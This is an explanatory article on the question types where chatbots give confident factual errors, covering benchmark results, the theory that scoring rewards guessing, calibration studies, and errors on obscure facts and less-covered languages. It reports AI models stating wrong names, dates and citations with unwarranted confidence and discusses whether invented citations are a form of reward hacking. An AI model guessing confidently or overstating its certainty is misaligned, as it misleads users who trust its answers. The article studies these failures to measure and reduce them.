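# Question types on which general-purpose chatbots give confident factual errors

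## What a confident factual error is and how it is counted

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. Most of their answers to everyday questions are right, but some are false, and a false answer often reads just like a true one. For example, a short ton of coke made from bituminous coal gives off 24.8 million British thermal units (Btu) when it burns. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) prints a sample wrong reply to a question about this figure, "28.0 million Btu per short ton". The reply has the right unit, a believable size and the requested one decimal place, so only someone who knew the figure or looked it up would catch the mistake.

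Confident factual errors are concentrated in certain types of question, including questions about obscure people and places, references to books and papers, or recent news, and questions that contain a false assumption. Many people are exposed to these errors. *New sources of inaccuracy* (Shao, 2025) cites an Ipsos survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. Error rates fell sharply between 2025 and late 2026, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested and when.

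### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program that predicts text. Developers train the model on a huge collection of writing. It repeatedly guesses the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only a piece of a word), and after each guess the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next guess a little better. To answer a question, the trained model computes how likely each possible next word is, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

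A model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. If thousands of documents say that Paris is the capital of France, the model learns to complete that sentence, and the fact becomes part of its stored knowledge, which is what it can recall from training without looking anything up. A figure that appeared only once or twice in the training text may leave hardly any trace. When a fact is missing, the model still produces a likely-looking word or number, such as 28.0 for the heat in a ton of coke.

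After this first stage, a model only continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and is largely the source of a chatbot's helpful, assured manner. People or automated graders rate the model's replies, and developers adjust it towards the replies that get high ratings. Post-training can also teach a model to answer "I don't know", but it teaches the model to guess wherever a guess is rated higher than that answer.

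Many chatbots can also search the web. To produce a search-backed answer, the software retrieves pages and the model uses their text to write its response. Shao judges that retrieval can improve accuracy but that errors persist. In one of Shao's examples, from February 2025, the AI Overview summary that appears with Google's search results took an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers from a web page and presented it as fact.

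Stored knowledge still matters when a model can search, because the model has to work out what to search for. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis' factual benchmark, gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly meant Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on the wrong pages.

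### Error, doubt and abstention

A confident factual error is a false statement of fact that does not express enough doubt for how likely it is to be wrong. One example is the sample reply to the coke question that gives "28.0" with no caveat. Another reply to that question, "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table", is an abstention, which is a reply that gives a refusal or a statement such as "I don't know" instead of an answer.

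Some replies are hedged, such as "probably about 28, but I'm not sure". A hedge warns the reader accurately only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each marked as 60% sure, and 60 are right. The other 40 are errors, but the stated confidence was accurate. If only 10 were right, the stated confidence would be misleading, and the 90 wrong answers would count as confident errors despite the hedge.

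Most research papers use the word "hallucination" for false or invented content that a model presents as fact. Shao stresses that, unlike a lie, it involves no intent to deceive. The term covers more than confident factual errors, and researchers measure it in different ways. Some tests count contradictions between a model's output and a document it was given, while others, like the one below, check answers against facts about the world. Hallucination rates from different tests may therefore not be comparable.

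### The AA-Omniscience test

AA-Omniscience went public in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated question writer, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, drew the questions from authoritative publications and discarded ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, each with one short, exact answer. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas Supreme Court case of 1963. (Faulkner County. The sample wrong reply puts it in Polk County.)

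The models answer without web search or other tools. They are instructed to give only the answer, and to say so if they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second AI model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. This setup comes close to isolating confident factual errors, because a model that was explicitly invited to abstain and still gives only a wrong answer has shown the reader no sign of doubt.

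Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partly correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for abstentions. Jackson and colleagues report three measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The paper's net score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include abstentions and partial answers. Its denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate is not the chance that a given answer is false.

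In November 2025, for example, GPT-5 at its "high" setting, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, had an accuracy of 39%. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions. So about 49% of all its answers were wrong, about 12% were abstentions or partly correct, and the net score was near −10. Among the answers that were plainly right or plainly wrong, about 56% were wrong.

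Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had a slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but the best net score of the 36 models, 4.8. Only two other models scored above zero. Its score implies that it answered about 31% of the questions wrong, which is consistent with the 48% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported at the launch. It abstained or gave only a partial answer on roughly a third of the questions. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but with a hallucination rate of 26% it still finished ahead of GPT-5 (high).

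Whether a model should guess depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the net score, a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so a guess with probability *q* of being right earns q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues consider a penalty of half a point for a later version, which would lower the threshold to one in three. A much heavier penalty seems right for a question about a drug dose. At nine points per error, a model should answer only if it has a better than 90% chance of being right. Oddly, a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 under the net score, with a score of zero, though every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

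### Standings in November 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of its methods, the company removed the questions that had become too easy to separate the models and the 600 that it had published, added new questions, and repaired faulty ones. A different AI model now does the grading. The company warns that scores are not directly comparable across the two versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at the launch that models scored an average of 2 points lower on the new version, with a median drop of 0.6. So the rise in the top net score from 4.8 to 54 in a year cannot be due to the new questions.

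At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54) on the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%). Most of the remaining figures below for the newer models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Values marked ≈ are calculated from the others using the formulas above. "High" and "max" are settings for how much reasoning the model does.

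| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 (Nov 2025) | 39% | 81% | ≈49% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 (Nov 2025) | 36% | 48% | ≈31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 (Nov 2025) | 16% | 26% | ≈22% | ≈−6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 (autumn 2026) | 58% | 11% | ≈5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1.1 (autumn 2026) | ≈65% | 50% | ≈17% | 48 |
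| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 (autumn 2026) | 48% | 4% | ≈2% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 (autumn 2026) | 68% | ≈69% | ≈22% | 46 |

The chatbots in the last two rows have the same net score but behave very differently. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answered about 20 more correctly than Argon and about 20 more wrongly. Fable 5.1 would be more useful to someone who checks every answer, but someone who takes answers on trust would be much safer with Argon, though they would get no full answer about half the time.

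Over the year, some models improved mainly by recalling more, while others also guessed less often when their recall failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a hallucination rate of 50% in October 2026, about the same as Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. Opus 5.5 gives fewer wrong answers than its predecessor mainly because it can recall more, and it still guesses about as often when its recall fails. Google's models improved in both ways. In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, but a year later Gemini models had the two lowest rates on the leaderboard. Newer models have already changed the accuracy ranking. By 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2.

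### Hard questions and everyday use

These percentages do not measure how often a chatbot will be wrong about everyday matters such as a recipe or a train journey. The error rates are high partly because the test's questions were tried on leading models and selected to be hard enough, and version 1.1 dropped those that had since become easy. If a model answers 98% of a person's everyday questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% on the rest, it gives a wrong answer to one question in a hundred. Even the 50% rate might not apply to everyday questions, since Jackson and colleagues caution against assuming that their reliability groupings hold for questions of another difficulty. Models also get wrong some questions that people find easy, and a test of expert knowledge will not detect those errors.

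Ordinary use differs from the test in other ways. A chatbot with web search can look up the heating value of coke, which should remove many of the errors that come from weak recall. But few people start by telling the chatbot that no answer is better than a wrong one, and without that instruction a model may guess more. Everyday replies also run to several paragraphs and contain many separate claims, while a test answer is a single name or number.

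The grading is also strict. One model answered that version "1.5" of NumPy, a software library, introduced a certain feature. The reference answer was "1.5.0", and the grading instructions class the shorter form as incorrect, although it would mislead few programmers. Coverage is narrower than the range of topics suggests. All the questions in the original set are in English, many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, and fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first became public in 2025.

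## Why a wrong answer sounds as sure as a right one

Many of a chatbot's false answers come from pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Post-training could replace most of them with "I don't know", but the tests developers use to compare models rarely give credit for that reply, and the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones.

### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

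A model can learn to spell from a limited amount of text because spelling follows patterns that carry over to new sentences. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a thousand other people's birthdays don't help a model work out Adam Kalai's. If it hasn't learned the date from its training text, it can only guess. It still completes "Adam Kalai was born on" with a date, because a date usually follows words like these.

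Kalai and colleagues make this argument exact by linking two tasks: producing a valid answer and recognising one. Take a large set of questions with answers attached, where half the answers are valid ones from the training text and half are wrong ones picked at random. A language model can sort this set, because it assigns a probability to every answer. Count an answer as valid if its probability is above 1/E and as wrong otherwise, where E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday). Then:

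Share of false answers the model produces ≥ 2 × (share of the set it sorts wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers to a question. A birthday question has two, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about half a percent. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's answers to which it gives a probability above 1/E and the share of training answers to which it does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

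The factor of 2 arises because wrong dates fill half the set. For any one person, 364 wrong dates share that half equally, so each takes up 1/(2E) of the set. The sorting accepts a wrong date only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice that share. The sorting can also wrongly reject a true answer because its probability is too low. When δ is small, low-probability answers have about the same total weight in the model's output as in the training text. The few true ones among them can account for very little of that weight, so false answers account for the rest.

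For birthdays that the training text never mentions, the sorting can do no better than chance. It gets half the set wrong, so the formula gives a share of false answers close to 100%.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing using an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of observations in a sample that occur only once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts corrections of about two percentage points for 100 million training examples. Country capitals all appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), reports that experiments by Miao and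 Kearns largely confirm this relationship.

References to books and papers fit the rule less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear in many places, yet chatbots have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem does not make false answers inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors. But it would predict text badly and have a large δ. To stop a model from guessing, post-training has to move it away from imitating its training text.

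### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *q* of being right scores *q* points on average, which is more than abstaining scores, however small *q* is. For example, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI graders to score replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

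Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that guesses over one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. Both abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite making far more errors. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, GPT-5-mini overtook it when the question stated that errors carried no penalty and that the model should make its best guess. With more guessing, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%.

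A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold *t*. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at t/(1 − t) points, with one point for a right answer and zero for an abstention. The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q − t. So answering beats abstaining exactly when q is greater than t.

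For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70% chance, it loses 0.2 points on average, and at 75% it breaks even. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, and the net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to t = 0.5.

Error penalties are an old idea, familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it, and doing so in the main benchmarks, because developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests. In February 2026 they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading this precaution looked harmful. Gemini's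 accuracy, for instance, fell from 71% to 61%, although its net score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. With the scoring rule stated in the question, the precaution raised the scores of all four models at every penalty.

However, stating the penalty did not stop the models from guessing. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

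### How much the incentive explains

It is easy to prove that common tests reward guessing, but harder to show how much of chatbots' guessing results from that reward. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to abstain, but do not separate them experimentally.

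Naboulsi tried to separate the possible causes by asking twelve open-weight models 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Some of the models were only pretrained, and others had been trained further. Invented citations were more common after post-training (56.7%) than before it (4.8%). If the incentive were responsible, the rise should have been steepest on the questions where the incentive to invent was strongest, but Naboulsi found no such pattern, even after adding three more models. Asking for citations sharply increased invention in the post-trained models, perhaps only because they follow instructions to supply sources.

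Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive is "possibly, but not proven". The evidence fits the incentive explanation but doesn't rule out simpler ones. A proper test would have to change the reward during training. The models were also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

Kalai and colleagues also address the objection that web search will make guessing unnecessary. They reply that a search can fail, and ordinary grading then still rewards a guess. Some questions also have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. They concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they question a chatbot, so a test without one is closer to real use. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess...".

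### Post-training and the assured tone

A model's internal probabilities can be quite different for a guess and for a well-learned fact. Suppose the model gives one date a probability of 30% and spreads the rest over many others. The reply contains a single date and doesn't show how probable the others were. Readers can see the uncertainty only if the reply includes it in words, which depends largely on post-training.

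After pretraining, these internal probabilities are fairly well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good replies, and much less so afterwards. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, argued in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), that training destroys calibration when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study by Xie and colleagues similarly found that models trained to imitate example answers tend to stay calibrated, while training on rewards makes them overconfident.

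The way people rate replies adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review of the theory, notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train a second model that scores replies automatically, and it learns the same preference. But post-training also makes chatbots less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories from the training text.

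Several studies have compared a model's internal probabilities with the confidence it states when asked. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) used 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90% for Llama 3.1 to 100% for GPT-3.5, and it was consistently above 80% for every model, whether the answer was right or wrong. The internal probabilities were also high, but for every model they were above 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones. When a model was wrong, it had often spread its probability over several options.

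On a Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 165 of its 166 right answers and for 67 of its 71 wrong ones, according to *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025). Checking only the answers rated below 8 would have found 4 of the 71 errors.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the cause in the numbers that models compute while answering. In the models tested, these numbers contain both a usable estimate of whether the answer is right and the confidence the model is about to state. The two are almost unrelated (the cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so useful information about doubt does not reach the reader. When the researchers shifted the stated confidence to match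 the internal estimate, it became much better calibrated.

### Familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, suggests why a chatbot may decline one question and invent an answer to the next. The study traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model then in commercial use, takes to produce its replies, and found that the model declines to answer by default. When a question concerns something the model has learned about, certain internal features (patterns of activity linked to a concept) become active and suppress the refusal.

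The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* (2025) explains. The model then makes up an answer. This would explain why a chatbot may give false details about a well-known person yet decline to answer questions about an obscure one.

It also fits the birthday example, because a researcher's name may appear in thousands of documents and his birthday in one or none. But nobody has shown that DeepSeek-V3 went wrong this way, and Anthropic's evidence comes from one small model that newer ones have since replaced.

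### Confidence before and after a task

After trying a task, people often correct their view of how good they are at it. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, tested whether chatbots do the same. In one of its five experiments, 164 people, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash tried to identify hand-drawn sketches. After five practice sketches with feedback, they predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then did those 20 without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. The researchers ran each chatbot 30 times, in May and June 2024.

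| | Actual average score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became slightly more accurate, while both chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14 out of 20.

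Confidence in individual sketches was more informative. A standard measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.79, ChatGPT 0.76 and Gemini 0.74, though Gemini's score is based on very few right answers. The chatbots were overconfident overall, but their confidence still tended to be lower when they were wrong.

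Chatbots estimated their own accuracy better when forecasting. Asked to predict American football results over several weeks in 2023–24, ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and had estimated 67.1%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra correctly predicted an average of 6.13 of nine Oscar winners in 2024, matching its estimate, while people got 3.65 and had estimated 4.29. Overconfidence therefore depends on the task as well as the model. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025), Bittel's summary for the university, gives Cash's advice to ask a chatbot how sure it is about important answers and to distrust those for which it reports low confidence. High confidence is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than low confidence is that it is wrong.

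### Calibration in 2026

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. Confidence was below accuracy on easy tests and furthest above it on hard ones, a pattern also found in people. This is likely because accuracy drops faster than confidence as questions get harder.

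To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the team asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also had to give the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the real probability from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability was 34.2%, but the real one was 9.6%. Across all ranges, the five models that reason at length before answering had an average confidence of 53.5% and scored 54.2%, while the six that don't had an average confidence of 66.5% and scored 52.8%.

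Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time.

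The gap between companies was still visible in September 2026. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, found that the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98%, while its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

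Even a very capable model's confidence may be only a rough guide to whether it is right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, then try 87 of them. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were of some use in predicting which problems it would solve. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six leading models on a very different task, judging which answer a 17-year-old had written. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Some models consistently sounded more confident than others, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had produced it.

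Some laboratories have begun to count wrong answers against their models. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model, uses the same kind of net score as AA-Omniscience. A model can still do well on such a score while stating as fact many things that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

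## Obscure people, places and specialist details

Chatbots make more mistakes about a minor river than about the Rio Grande. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many facts that each appear only rarely in the training text. Models recall far more of these facts than they did in 2022, but they still give wrong names and dates for many of the ones they don't recall.

### Why rare facts are hard to recall

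Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their research survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that a fact found in only one or two training documents leaves a weak trace in the model, which later training on more common material can overwrite. Rare names also tend to break into several tokens, which weakens the signal further. And a model can often predict text quite well from a generic guess, such as that someone born in 18th-century France was a peasant, without learning anything about that person.

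*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that models answer a question more accurately when more of their training documents mention both its subject and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are the documents that name both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

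People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions don't seem to be inherently harder. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, most of which the model had already got wrong. The documents themselves therefore seem to make the difference, although the document counts were rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained anything useful.

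In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured how well known a subject was by the number of views of its Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered 35% of their 14,000 questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects. A far smaller model answered about 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so size seemed to help very little with obscure subjects. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to do well on rare facts, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM had.

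### Well-known and little-known subjects in 2026

The popularity effect persists in newer models. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two small open models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They sorted each category into three tiers, each with a third of the category's Wikipedia page views. The top tier for rivers has only 81 entries, including the Rio Grande and the Yangtze, while England's River Yare is in the bottom tier. An AI model then split each reply into claims and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia page.

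| Share of claims that the page supports (English) | Well known | Middle | Little known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5, cars | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 53% | 48% | 32% |

The third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored about the same as Llama. An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength, which the storm's own page did not confirm but other Wikipedia pages did. Since pages on obscure subjects tend to have less detail, the real drop is probably smaller than the table shows. When the checker could also use Wikipedia search results, GPT-5's gap between well-known and little-known rivers shrank from 24 points to 13.

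River lengths give a cleaner comparison, because Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, lists a figure for each river. GPT-5's typical error rose from 51 km for well-known rivers to 99 km for little-known ones, even though the little-known ones are generally shorter. Its answers for little-known rivers were off by 17% on average, against 63% for Llama and 80% for Qwen. These percentages are approximate, as Wikidata has mistakes of its own. (It gave the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles, where Wikipedia had 156.)

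The length of a reply gives readers little warning of errors. GPT-5 made an average of 30 claims about a well-known river and 27 about a little-known one.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) compared 20 models in September and October 2026. They asked each model to list everything it knew about each of 500 subjects picked at random from Wikipedia, or to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. An AI judge then compared a sample of the claims with passages from Wikipedia and other web pages.

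| Model | Claims that the sources contradict |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.2% |

The true error rates are probably higher, because the judge could neither confirm nor refute about 44% of claims. The judge also agreed with human raters only 83% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The mistakes were often minor and believable. One model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977 instead of 1970, and another called Marie-Françoise Plissart French, though she is Belgian. The comparison does not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

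### Dates and relationships go wrong most often

Chatbots are more likely to get some kinds of fact wrong than others. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) turned 2,000 Wikidata entries into questions and asked GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B to answer them without web search. They define the hallucination rate as the share of attempted questions that the model answered wrongly, so it is not comparable with the rate in AA-Omniscience.

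For English facts, GPT-4o was wrong on 34.2% of questions about dates and periods and 31.7% of those about relationships between people or organisations. It was wrong less often on quantities (16.5%) and locations (12.8%). The breakdown by type covers only GPT-4o, an older model, so the ranking is probably a better guide to current chatbots than the percentages.

Places may be easier than birthdays partly because a model can guess them. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high even when the subject was obscure, since a name often suggests a nationality but not a birthday.

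Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by the kind of mistake:

- In 34%, the model confused the subject with a related one, often with a similar name.
- In 28%, it swapped dates, for example by giving a date of death as a date of birth.
- In 24%, it gave a wrong number with the right unit.
- The remaining 14% had no clear source of confusion.

### How neighbouring facts supply the answer

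In about six in ten of those errors, the model seems to have used a real name or date that belonged to something else. For example, in *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked 29 models for his biography and marked the replies himself. DeepSeek V3.1 credited him with RepairThemAll, a tool his former students had built without him.

DeepSeek probably made this error because it had learned to link Monperrus's name with software that repairs faulty programs. He did write one such tool, Astor, and documents about RepairThemAll concern the same subject and some of the same people. Once a reply reaches a phrase such as "he developed", the names of tools from that field become likely continuations, and nothing in this process checks who built which tool. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has traced DeepSeek's internal steps in this case.

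Other mistakes were similarly close to the truth. Models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 (it was 2008) and placed it at Lille or Bordeaux (it was Rennes). By his count, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 made no errors, Gemini 3 Pro made four and the small GPT-OSS-20B made at least ten. This is weak evidence for ranking models because it covers only one person and one prompt, and especially because the longest reply was eight times the length of the shortest, which gave it more room for errors.

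A model can confuse two people even when it can correctly state the fact that distinguishes them. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Without web search, eight set-ups of leading models picked the wrong scientist on 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 questions. In many of these cases, the model had correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact.

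Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of competing associations. Under its assumptions, roughly:

(chance of the wrong answer) / (chance of the right answer) ≥ (frequency of the wrong association in training) / (frequency of the right one)

If the training text contains the wrong association 20 times as often as the right one, the wrong answer is at least about 20 times as likely. The derivation assumes that the description doesn't make either name more plausible relative to the other. The best set-up picked the right scientist 97.5% of the time, so it must usually have used the deciding fact. The formula describes what happens when a model ignores such a fact, but doesn't predict how often that happens.

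### Other languages, local facts and specialist codes

Chatbots are less reliable on facts from less-represented languages. In the FactNet test, GPT-4o's hallucination rate rose from 22.4% in the best-covered group of languages to 35.7% in the middle group and 44.1% in the least-covered one. Qwen's rose from 27.8% to 48.3%. Shen and colleagues worded the questions in English, so the increase probably has more to do with how rarely people write about these facts than with how well the models handle the languages.

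Braslavski and colleagues varied the language of the reply. Wikipedia supported 55% of GPT-5's claims about rivers when it replied in English and 38% when it replied in Chinese. For disasters, the figures were 66% and 40%. Part of these gaps comes from the checking. Chinese Wikipedia contains less to check against, and when the team translated a set of hand-marked claims into Chinese, the automatic checker scored them about 8 points lower than people had.

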